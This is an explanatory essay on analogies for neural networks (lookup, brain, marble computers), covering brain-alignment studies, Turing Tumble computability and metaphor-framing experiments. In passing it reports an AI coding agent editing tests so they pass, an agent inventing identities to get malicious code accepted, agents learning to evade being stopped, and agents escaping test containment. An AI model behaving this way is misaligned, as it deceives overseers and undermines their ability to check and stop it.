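Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers may trust each one as a record that a person once checked. That trust can be misplaced, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday. However, no one has tested whether people who think of chatbots this way trust them more.

The same analogy can lead a more sceptical listener to dismiss new work as copying. If a model only returns stored text, someone must already have written whatever it produces. That cannot be true of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Borrowed ideas are harder to detect than copied text. A search for matching passages could not settle the dispute over whether OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem drew on Tristan Buckmaster's method.

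This scepticism could also affect judgements of risk, because an official who believes that a model only retrieves published material may conclude that it offers a criminal no more than a good library would. To check that, evaluators have to see whether the model can solve problems with no published solution.

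## The brain: what artificial networks share with biological ones

Analogies to autocomplete, parrots and lookup tables make a neural network sound simple, but people readily compare it to a brain because of its name, which makes it sound complex. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of nerve cells. Each artificial neuron in the model fired only when enough of the neurons connected to it had fired. Researchers still call the units of neural networks neurons, although most now output a number from a range instead of either firing or not.

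McCulloch and Pitts gave no procedure for training such a network. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which adjusted the strengths of its connections when it sorted an example wrongly. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes it as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors and quotes a *New York Times* headline of 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself." Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes another *Times* headline, "Embryo of Computer Designed to Read and Grow Wiser". The machine recognised simple patterns, but Rosenblatt claimed that assembly lines could one day produce brains that were "conscious of their existence".

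Edmund Berkeley called early computers "giant brains" in the title of a 1949 book, although their designers had not copied nerve cells. People also compare brains to machines. *AI as a flying blue brain?* (2022), an essay from HIIG, a German internet research institute, points out that people once likened the brain to telegraphs and hydraulic machines, and now liken it to a computer. Someone who hears that a network is like a brain may therefore already picture the brain as a kind of computer.

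### What they have in common

The brain analogy is strongest on how a neural network stores what it has learned, where it is more accurate than comparing the network to a database. A database keeps each entry in its own place. In a language model, a word such as "dog" corresponds to a pattern across thousands of numbers, each of which also helps represent many other words. The pattern for "dog" is closer to the one for "wolf" than to the one for "spoon", so some of what the model learns about dogs carries over to wolves. Brains also seem to spread much of what they know over many cells, and they too learn it from experience.

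Researchers have also compared the two directly. They record a person's brain activity during a story and give a language model the same words. For each word, they take the list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from one of the model's layers, and find the multipliers that best predict the brain signal:

predicted signal = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

They fit this formula on part of the story and test it on the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

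*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) used this method with nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The researchers fitted a separate formula for every layer, at every electrode, at each of 161 moments from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after.

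The researchers tested when each layer best predicted brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language, early layers predicted best near the start of the word and later layers some time afterwards. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of its best prediction was 0.85. It was 0.93 in the temporal pole, where the first layer predicted best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. A region closer to the early processing of sound showed no clear order. These figures are for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, but the researchers also found the pattern for words it had failed to predict, and with the newer model Llama 2.

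The figure of 0.85 measures how regularly the timing shifts from layer to layer, not how much of the brain's activity the model predicts. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that models and brains process language in "surprisingly similar ways". But they suggest that an area of the brain may repeat similar steps over time, whereas a model passes each word through a stack of separate layers.

In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used recordings from the same podcast and found that larger models predicted brain activity better, up to about 7 billion parameters. They suspect the improvement stopped there because half an hour of speech contains few of the rare constructions that only the largest models have learned.

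### What a good prediction shows

A language model might predict brain activity because both reflect the same words, not because the model and the brain process those words in the same way. Similarly, a comedy's subtitles could help someone predict when an audience will laugh, although subtitles and audiences do not work alike. Some predictions of brain activity have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with language.

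Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the recordings behind the field's most cited study, from 2021. That study had split its measurements at random between fitting and testing. This put many test measurements close to ones used for fitting, and brain activity at one moment resembles activity at the next. Hadidi and colleagues built a model using only information about which measurements were close together, and none about language. With the random split, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they held out continuous stretches for testing instead, its score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

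They then checked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success they could explain with simple information: a word's position in the text, the rate at which words arrived and, for one dataset, fixed word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every sentence.

| Recordings | Simple information | Share of GPT-2 XL's success explained | Recording sites where GPT-2 XL added to the prediction |
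|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of 10 people reading passages | Position, word rate, word vectors | Over 85% | About 3.4% |
| Electrodes in 5 people reading sentences | Position, word rate | Over 80% | About 4.7% |
| Scans of 5 people hearing stories | Position, word rate | Nearly 100% | None |

*Results of the reanalysis by Hadidi and colleagues, with continuous stretches held out for testing.*

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these three small datasets. Samuel Nastase, who co-wrote both podcast studies, reviewed an earlier version of their paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He accepted the criticism of dividing data at random but warned readers not to extend it to the whole field, since many groups, including his own, hold out continuous stretches of data. Hong and colleagues found that language models predicted brain activity during the podcast much better than fixed word vectors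 did.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, based on scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. A language model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, but fixed word vectors did as well or better overall. Deeper layers did not consistently match regions that handle more complex processing. The difference in instruments may explain part of the conflict. The scanner took one image every two seconds, so it would have missed the split-second shifts that Goldstein's electrodes recorded. Yang and colleagues also used an older, fairly small main model and gave it only one sentence at a time.

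Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a stricter standard and found that none of 146 comparisons met it. Controls such as random numbers, or the model's own numbers shifted in time, accounted for the apparent successes. But on one dataset, recorded during a podcast, one person's brain activity also failed part of the test when Jia used it instead of a model to match another person's. A language model's failure on those recordings is therefore weak evidence that it differs from a brain.

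Other studies suggest a closer match. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations survived several checks and depended on the model having learned human language. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared single units in 12 models with single points in brain scans. The average correlation was only about 0.07, but it fell by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another when the researchers mixed the units without losing any of their combined information. Mixing should have made no difference if only that combined information mattered. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models trained to stop predicting brain activity became substantially worse at language tasks, which could happen if brains and models need the same information about language, even if they use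 it differently.

There is good evidence that models and brains represent some of the same information, but much weaker evidence that they process it in the same steps. None of these studies tests whether a model is reliable or has feelings. Much of this work also used GPT-2 XL, which never went through the post-training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

### Differences that affect judgement

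Goldstein and colleagues note that a model's training text would take a person hundreds or thousands of years to hear. Children learn to speak from far less, and they learn among people and objects. The standard training method also calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and neuroscientists have not established that brains do anything equivalent.

A person's brain keeps changing, whereas most companies freeze a model's weights before releasing it. If a nurse misreads a dosage chart and a colleague corrects her, she will probably read it properly next time. A chatbot that one user has corrected may repeat the mistake with the next user.

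A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has the file can make an exact copy, including everything the model has learned. This makes some kinds of control easier. A company can go back to an earlier version, although it can't recall copies of weights it has published. Researchers can put the same model through a thousand variations of a test, or change its internal activity, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with that of California. People who think of a network as an artificial brain may not realise that this is possible, since no employer can do it with an employee.

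The number of connections in a network or a brain is a poor guide to its ability. According to Hong and colleagues, a cubic millimetre of the brain's cortex contains about 150 million synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A model with 70 billion weights has as many connections as there are in slightly less than half a cubic centimetre of cortex. But a synapse does more than a weight, which only multiplies its input by a number. A nerve cell also fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip performs billions of operations in the same time. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed differences in speed and in parallel processing in a book published in 1958, the year of the perceptron headlines.

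A language model also has no body. It does not tire, feel pain or need food, and it did not learn from dropping a glass that glass can break. Much of what people assume about one another depends on having such experiences in common.

### Conclusions that people carry over

In *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, Boucher (2021) warned readers of the European Parliament's research service that comparisons with the mind may tempt people to give software tasks it cannot do, and then to blame the software instead of whoever delegated the task. He also thought these comparisons present people and machines as rivals for the same work. He gave arguments for these claims but no data. Cheng and colleagues found that Americans who compared AI to a brain tended to trust it more, but the trust may have come first. Comparing a network to a brain can also make people underestimate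 it, which Boucher does not discuss.

The 1958 headline about a computer that would "grow wiser" suggests that a network matures like a child, and some judges have since compared training with human learning. Someone who accepts this comparison may excuse a chatbot's mistakes as immaturity and wait for it to outgrow them. New versions often make fewer mistakes, but only because a company trained them further. Without further training, a model could process a million benefit claims over five years and not learn from any of them.

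People may also expect a network to fail as a person would. Exams work for people because human abilities tend to go together, so a doctor who can diagnose a rare disease will probably also notice that a patient's chart contains two different birthdays. A model's abilities are less even. GPT-4, for example, had trouble decoding ciphers when the message was an improbable sentence, though a person who knew the rule could decode any sentence. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a forum overview, does cite evidence that networks match human errors in several domains. But a good exam score still guarantees less about a model's other abilities than it would about a person's.

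The comparison with the brain can also lead people to assume that a model has human motives. People want food, safety and company partly because they have bodies and ancestors who needed these things. A model learns from a great deal of human writing during pretraining, so it can write as though it wanted the same things. The sentence "I understand how you feel" is poor evidence that a chatbot has felt something similar or will take care not to hurt the user, as a friend would, but a user who reads it may suppose both.

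A system without human motives can still be unsafe. The agent that invented online identities to get malicious code accepted did not need ambition or spite to do so. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may learn to get around obstacles, including a person's attempt to stop it. Someone who looks only for anger, greed or a wish for power could miss this behavior.

The brain comparison also suggests that intelligence is a single scale with a human level on it, and that a machine becomes dangerous only when it reaches that level. If a system's skills are uneven, there is no single point at which it reaches human level. A program that could not run a household might still find flaws in software faster than most experts.

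Someone who pictures a single artificial brain will also underestimate how much work thousands of agents can do in four days, whether the task is a proof or a cyberattack. If OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents all ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to work that many hours.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose three people check a design, and each has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand times:

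0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three copies of a model share a blind spot, all three could miss the flaw as often as one time in ten, though the true figure may be lower because random sampling makes their answers vary. But a hospital that replaces three doctors with three copies of a model could lose the benefit of a second opinion, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than any of the doctors. An attacker who finds wording that misleads one copy can also try it on all the others. People can share blind spots too, but a brain can't be copied thousands of times as a model can.

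### The glowing brain

Many people encounter the comparison as a picture. Better Images of AI's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023) lists a glowing brain among the stock images that dominate public communication about AI, from book covers to policy reports. In AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025), Tania Duarte, who co-wrote the guide, argues that such images mislead people about what the technology can do, hide its makers' responsibility and disempower the public. According to HIIG's essay, the images send a mixed message, because a brain suggests kinship while the usual blue, green and purple suggest coldness and distance.

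News coverage may be more varied than these critics imply. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images that six German print publications ran with articles about AI in 2019 and 2022–23. Human figures, not robots, dominated. Readers of those publications may have seen fewer science-fiction clichés than people who search the web for pictures of AI.

Critics of glowing-brain images of AI have little experimental evidence to draw on. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey. Participants saw virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films or no picture. Some also read a text that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box or as both. People who read about social progress supported AI more than those who read about Pandora's box. The pictures changed opinions about developing, funding or banning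 AI only in combination with the texts, so a headline may matter more than the picture beside it. The experiment cannot show whether a glowing brain leads people to overestimate a system, because none of the pictures showed a brain and the questions measured support for AI, not beliefs about how it works or how far to trust it.

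## Marble machines: what very simple parts can compute

Each part of a neural network only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function, and a patient person could do every step on paper, though comparing the network to a brain makes its parts sound lifelike. Some people conclude that a network is just arithmetic, as mechanical as marbles rolling down a board, and so cannot think, surprise anyone or become a threat. Marble computers exist, and computer scientists have proved much about what they can do, so part of this argument can be tested exactly.

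### The argument that it is only maths

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) calls it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill humanity. AI, he writes, is "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control. He argues that it has no goals because it did not evolve to fight for survival as animals did, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Hays (2024) reports in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* that Andreessen later used the same idea against regulation, writing that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Andreessen's firm has invested in several AI companies, including OpenAI.

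The statistician Cynthia Rush made the point more cautiously at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. She described ChatGPT as an equation that maps a question to an output. Because "it's still math at the bottom", she found it hard to see the system becoming so dangerous, at least in the short term.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has replied that a brain is maths too, since a neuron adds up signals and fires. He said that by Andreessen's logic nobody should have been afraid of Hitler. According to Hays, he meant that the argument would imply everything is harmless, because anything can be classed as maths.

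Defenders of the "only maths" view can answer that describing something with maths does not turn it into maths. Equations describe a hurricane, but running them on a computer damages no buildings. This is their best point, since a calculation does nothing to the world by itself. But people connect calculations to things in the world. An aircraft's autopilot also does arithmetic, and the results move the control surfaces on the wings. Aviation authorities regulate autopilots without restricting arithmetic in general. Knowing that a network only calculates therefore doesn't tell us whether it can do harm, which depends on how good its results are and what they control.

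Andreessen himself does not apply the argument when he describes AI's benefits. Earlier in the essay, he promises every child an infinitely patient and compassionate tutor. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, calls this a bait and switch. If arithmetic can produce a tutor's patience, it can presumably also produce unwanted behaviour.

The essay also assumes that a machine would need to want to hurt people before it could be dangerous. At the museum debate, the host asked Rush how evil could get into a program made entirely of maths. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the danger is indifference, not evil. His example was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which sometimes edits the tests its program has to pass to make them easier. Soares's wider forecast is that indifferent machines will end up killing everyone. Eric Schmidt,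 Google's former chief executive, objected that this forecast contains an enormous number of assumptions, but the example of the edited tests does not depend on them.

### A mill and a room

In his *Monadology* of 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that no mechanism can produce perception.

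A visitor to an enlarged pocket calculator would not see multiplication either, only switches, yet the calculator multiplies. Leibniz could reply that an engineer can explain how the switches multiply, whereas nobody has explained in that way what it is like to see red. The mill is therefore a serious argument about experience but a poor one about what a machine can do.

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a man who reads no Chinese follows an English rule book that specifies which characters to send out in response to those that come in. His replies pass for a native speaker's, although he doesn't know what they mean. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer would do. In one variation, the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes that copies the connections in a Chinese speaker's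 brain. The argument would be the same if the system used marbles instead of water.

Critics have long replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man does not, and Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. Searle assumes from the start that the room's replies in Chinese are perfect, so his story cannot show that a network will write bad legal briefs or fail to break into a server. People who use it that way have misread it. Searle also did not deny that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine that thinks.

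Grzankowski and colleagues argue that being a machine is not enough to rule out having a mind. They borrow the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen pal. Years of letters would convince most people that the pen pal had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to withdraw that judgement only because the pen pal turned out to be a machine. They treat that judgement as a starting point that further evidence can overturn, and they are much more cautious about attributing conscious experience than beliefs and desires.

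### How marbles count

In Turing Tumble, a toy released in 2018, a player fixes plastic parts to an upright board and releases a marble at the top. When the marble reaches the bottom, it presses one of two levers, and that lever releases the next marble, blue or red. The machine runs on its own until a part catches a marble or the supply runs out.

| Part | Number in the box | What it does |
|---|---|---|
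| Ramp | 30 | Sends every marble the same way |
| Crossover | 6 | Lets two paths cross |
| Bit | 10 | Sends a marble left or right depending on its tilt, then tips the other way |
| Gear bit | 8 | Works like a bit, but can connect to gears |
| Gear | 4 | Links gear bits so that they tip together |
| Interceptor | 3 | Catches a marble, which stops the machine |

*The parts of Turing Tumble, with the quantities listed by its maker, Upper Story.*

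The bits are the machine's memory. Suppose three of them stand in a column, with left meaning 0 and right meaning 1. If a marble finds the top bit at 0, it tips the bit to 1 and rolls past the other two. If it finds the top bit at 1, it tips the bit back to 0 and goes on to the next one, where the same thing happens. With the top bit written last, as the units are in an ordinary number, the column passes through these settings:

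000 → 001 → 010 → 011 → 100 → 101 → 110 → 111

These are the numbers from 0 to 7 in binary. When a marble tips a bit back to 0 and moves on to the next, that is the same as carrying the one in a school sum. The column as a whole counts marbles, though no single bit does. The same arrangement works on an older marble computer, the Digi-Comp II, and computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Power of the Digi-Comp II* points out that a column of 20 bits can count to 1,048,575. In one of Turing Tumble's puzzles, the machine adds 5 and 6.

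### An endless board

A system that can run every program must do much more than count and add. The standard test is whether it could simulate every Turing machine if it had unlimited memory and time. A system that passes is called Turing complete. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and it reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. Computer scientists accept the thesis that for every step-by-step procedure, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out, though no one can prove this.

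Pitt (2021), in *Turing Tumble is Turing-Complete*, uses a small example, a machine that changes a row of 1s into 0s.

| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| A | 0 | 0 | left | B |
| B | 1 | 0 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 0 | right | stop |

Suppose the tape reads 0110 and the machine starts in state A at the first 1. It moves right past both 1s to the final 0, switches to state B, and moves back left, changing each 1 to a 0. It stops when it reaches the 0 at the left edge. The whole run takes six steps.

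Pitt's board represents the tape as an endless column of identical units, one for each cell. Each unit has one bit for the cell's symbol and another that marks whether the machine is reading that cell. Gears connect neighbouring units, so a marble in one unit can also set the marker in the unit above. The bits in a control section at the top of the board record the machine's state.

At each step, a query marble rolls past the units until it reaches the one with the marker, where the symbol bit steers it to one of two triggers. The trigger releases a "0" or "1" marble into the control section. The state bits steer this marble onto a path reserved for that combination of state and symbol, and on its way down it sets the bits for the next state. It leaves on one of four tracks, one for each combination of writing 0 or 1 and moving left or right. It then rolls down to the marked unit, clears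 the marker, writes the symbol, sets the marker in the unit above or below, and releases the next query marble.

Each step uses two marbles, so the six steps of the example use twelve. Pitt proves that if the board matches the Turing machine after some number of steps, it also matches after the next step. Since the two match at the start, they match after every step. The control section has a fixed size for any given Turing machine, and only the column of tape units has to be endless.

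Pitt also considers how far the toy can be extended before it becomes a different toy. Allowing unlimited bits seems fair, because a fixed number can store only a fixed amount of information. Unlimited triggers are harder to accept, because each one needs a physical connection to a marble reservoir at the top of the board, however far down it is. He therefore designs a second version with a single trigger, in which the symbol travels back up the board through either an endless chain of gears or a ladder of short chains that moves it up one rung for each marble.

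The toy in the box is not Turing complete. Upper Story says that the gear bits make it so, but on the assumption that the board is large enough. For any one computation that eventually finishes, some finite board is big enough. No finite board is big enough for all of them. The box contains 18 parts that tip, so it has at most

2¹⁸ = 262,144

settings, and it comes with 40 marbles, so a run ends after 40 drops unless someone puts the marbles back. By the same strict standard a laptop is not Turing complete, because its memory is finite too.

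### Finite boards, with and without gears

Pitt shows that a finite board can imitate any finite computer, though with an extremely wasteful design. If the computer's memory holds n bits, the top of the board is a branching tree that sends a marble down a different path for each of the 2ⁿ possible contents. Along each path, parts connected back to the tree by gears write the memory's next contents. The design is in effect a lookup table, with one entry for each possible state of the computer. A computer whose only memory is eight 16-bit registers would need 2¹²⁸ paths, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

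Boards can be far smaller than that. In 2019 the computer scientist Matthew Johnson proved that predicting whether any marble will reach a given exit on a Turing Tumble board is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if a simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. So if an ordinary computer can do something in a reasonable number of steps, a board of reasonable size can do it too.

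Johnson also let the number of marbles grow exponentially with the size of the board. The problem then becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Theorists believe that many of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though no proof is known.

The Digi-Comp II, a wooden computer from the 1960s, seems to be weaker. Its balls roll past toggles that work like Turing Tumble's bits, and it can add, multiply, sort and do long division. But Aaronson found that, in a natural idealisation without connections between toggles, it can solve only the problems in a class called CC. The class is named after comparator circuits, whose only operation is sorting two bits. Every problem in CC is also in P, but theorists doubt the reverse.

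The probable reason is that the Digi-Comp II cannot amplify small differences. If y balls enter a toggle over the whole run, then

⌈y/2⌉ leave on one side and ⌊y/2⌋ on the other,

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. Seven balls split into four and three. Take one away and they split into three and three, so only one of the two outputs changes, and only by one. The same is true at every later toggle. Removing a ball at the top therefore changes the count at one exit by one and leaves the others as they were. In a general-purpose computer, by contrast, a single changed digit can alter everything that comes after it.

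The physicist David Deutsch objected that when a column of ten toggles has counted to 1,023, the next ball tips all ten back to zero, which looks like a small cause with a large effect. Aaronson accepts that this may be amplification but says it is not useful, because the design does not let a builder feed those ten results into other parts of the computation as needed. He suggests placing spare balls on ledges, where a passing ball would knock them loose. His colleague Charles Leiserson suggested letting some toggles control others.

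*Turing Tumble is P-Complete* (Hoover, 2019) shows how to build a duplicator from gears. A marble carrying a signal goes through the duplicator and tips a set of linked gear bits. The tipped bits send a later marble down a second route, so one signal starts two computations. With duplicators and a few simple gates, a board can carry out any calculation that a circuit of ordinary logic gates can.

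Both machines consist of balls and two-way switches that a child can understand, but one has full computing power and the other very probably does not. The power depends on how the parts can affect one another, so someone who looks at a single part cannot tell which machine it comes from.

### What the proofs mean for networks

The marble results show that a machine made of simple parts need not behave simply. A large enough board with the right arrangement of parts could do any calculation that a language model does, so running on marbles does not limit how good a machine's answers can be.

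Results about what simple parts can compute do not show that any given machine built from them is capable. Thirty ramps in a row only carry a marble to the bottom. A network with random weights uses the same operations as a trained one and produces gibberish. Turing completeness is common and easy to achieve, so inferring that a machine is intelligent because it is Turing complete is as bad a mistake as inferring that it is harmless because its parts are as simple as marbles. What a particular network can do depends on the weights it has learned in training.

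Theorists have also studied what transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can compute, as Johnson did for marble machines. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can compute only what a moderately sized circuit can, where the circuit's number of layers doesn't grow with the input. Theorists believe no such circuit can track the order of five numbered cups through a series of swaps, each acting on the result of the one before, however long the series is.

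A transformer can track the cups through a series of swaps if it writes out intermediate steps. After each swap it writes down the new order and reads it back before handling the next, so each pass has little to do. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem in P if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length. The written text works like the tape in a Turing machine. A single pass is more like one marble falling through a board with no lever at the bottom to release the next marble.

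These theorems are about idealised transformers, which calculate with slightly more precision as the input gets longer. A real model has fixed precision and a limit on how much text it can take in, so it is finite, like the boxed toy. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, so a trained model may still lose track of the cups after twenty swaps. An official who relies on a test in which a model must answer at once may greatly underestimate what the same model can do when it can write out its working first.

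### A marble chatbot

The marble picture is reassuring partly because marbles are slow. Take a model with 100 billion weights. For each token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Suppose that a marble board needs 1,000 tips of a bit for each operation and that ten bits tip every second. One token then takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 2 × 10¹³ seconds

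which is about 600,000 years. A board that had started on a reply of 300 tokens in the early Jurassic would be finishing about now.

No plausible change would make the marble chatbot fast enough for a conversation. The figure of 1,000 tips is only a guess, and a clever design might need fewer. Dividing the work among a billion boards running side by side, with no time lost between them, would still mean waiting five to six hours per token.

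A marble version of a neural network would still produce the same replies as the electronic one. If the electronic version can find a flaw in a bank's software, the marble version can too, but it would take several hundred million years. It would be harmless because it is so slow, not because it is mechanical, since a computer chip is just as mechanical. People who picture marbles when they ask whether a network is dangerous leave out speed, which is one of the things that makes it dangerous.

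Size also affects whether anyone can understand the machine. Upper Story advertises that players can see the logic of its toy, rather than having it hidden in a chip. That is true with a handful of bits, and it makes the toy a good answer to anyone who thinks a computer must have something magical inside. For the marble chatbot, watching the tips behind a single token at one per second would take more than six million years. Someone who watched them all could still have no idea why the machine produced that token.

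### Mechanical, so controllable?

Andreessen's description of AI ends with "controlled by people". He is right that people build and own these systems, and that matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible for them. But people can own a system that follows a rule at every step and still not control it.

The idea that a rule-following machine cannot surprise its makers goes back at least to Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine would originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered in 1950 that machines often surprised him because he gave them instructions without working out everything that followed. He argued that knowing some facts does not mean knowing all their consequences.

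A very small machine can run for a surprisingly long time before it stops. A Turing machine with five states and two symbols has at most ten rules, which fit on an index card. Mathematicians wanted to know the most steps such a machine can take on a blank tape if it eventually stops. In 1989 two researchers found one that takes 47,176,870 steps. It took until 2024 for an online collaboration to prove that no other machine that stops takes longer. On Pitt's board that run would use about 94 million marbles, and the parts would determine the path of each one.

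Turing had already proved in 1936 that no general method can answer questions of this kind, which are known as the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether any given program would ever stop on a given input. A programmer could use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if the program would stop and stopping if it would not.

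When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist. Similar reasoning applies to many other questions about what a program will do, such as whether it will ever delete a certain file. Because an endless Turing Tumble board can imitate any Turing machine, no method can determine for every arrangement of parts whether a marble will ever reach the interceptor that ends the run.

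*How Pinball Wizards Simulate a Turing Machine* (Adejoh, Jakoby and colleagues, 2025) shows that even one ball is enough for general computation. The paper studies an idealised pinball that bounces between walls, one-way gates and bumpers. It proves that predicting whether the ball will hit a target is at least as hard as the halting problem, even though the starting position and speed are known exactly and every bounce follows a simple law. The machine stores data in how late the ball crosses a line and how far along the line it crosses. It stores a 0 by halving an offset, and a 1 by adding one to the offset and then halving it. Doubling the offset recovers the last digit.

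Each stored digit needs finer precision than the one before. If the line is a metre long, then after 50 digits the machine has to distinguish positions closer together than the width of a proton. A real pinball table cannot do that, just as a real Turing Tumble board cannot be infinitely large.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake of citing the halting problem as proof that nobody can control advanced AI. Turing's theorem rules out a method that can determine whether any given program will halt, but it does not make any particular program unpredictable. For example, a program that counts to ten will clearly stop. Pitt's proof shows what a whole family of marble machines will do after any number of marbles. Engineers can also accept only programs that their methods can check, though this means rejecting some that would have been safe.

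The theorem does not strictly apply to finite machines. A machine with n two-way parts and an unlimited supply of marbles must return to an earlier setting within 2ⁿ drops if it has not stopped, and from then on it repeats itself. A computer could determine whether the toy as sold will stop by checking its 262,144 settings, but a laptop has far too many settings for this method to work. The software running a language model can end the run after 10,000 tokens, which guarantees that the model will stop but not that it will do nothing harmful first.

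Comparing the two marble computers gets closer to the real difficulty. Aaronson shows that the Digi-Comp II allows a shortcut. If a million balls enter a toggle, half a million leave on each side, so a person can work out the final position of every toggle by halving and adding, without following any balls. Johnson's PSPACE result implies that no such shortcut works for all Turing Tumble boards, unless theorists are badly wrong about which problems are hard. For some boards, there may be no way to predict the result of a very large number of marbles much faster than by letting them run.

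Developers can safely run a copy of a network, but they cannot run it on every input it might receive. Pitt could prove things about his boards because he had placed each part for a reason. Nobody chose a network's weights one by one, and no comparable proof exists for how a large language model behaves. Agents are even harder to test, because much of their input consists of web pages, error messages and replies that depend on what they did earlier.

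People can sometimes control a machine without being able to predict what it will do. A child can stop a marble machine by catching a marble, without knowing what the machine is calculating. Similarly, people can control an agent by limiting which files and networks it can reach, checking a record of its actions, and having a way to shut it down that it cannot interfere with. All of these controls have to work in practice, and in 2026 AI companies disclosed that during tests, agents had got out of the environments meant to contain them.

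## Experiments on whether analogies change beliefs and behaviour

The best-known experiments on whether a comparison changes people's judgement are about crime in Addison, an invented American city.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, and social reform, such as improving schools or reducing poverty. Of those who read about a beast, 74% favoured enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

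Thibodeau and Boroditsky had first asked other people how to deal with a real beast or virus. These people wanted to hunt the beast and then cage or kill it, and to trace the virus to its source and stop it spreading. Readers of the crime report apparently applied the same approaches to crime, as Gentner's account of analogy would predict. Few noticed the metaphor's influence, or at least few admitted it. Only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics.

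When only one word in the report's opening sentence differed, 71% of participants who read "beast" favoured enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". When participants instead gave a synonym for one of the words and then read a report that contained neither, the two groups answered alike, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. When the report opened with the metaphor, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to look further into policing or prisons. When the metaphor came last, it had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor shapes how people take in whatever they read after it. If so, an analogy at the start of a briefing should have more influence than one at the end, although the two experiments on position each had fewer than 200 participants. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau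 and Boroditsky found that the metaphor also influenced people who chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own.

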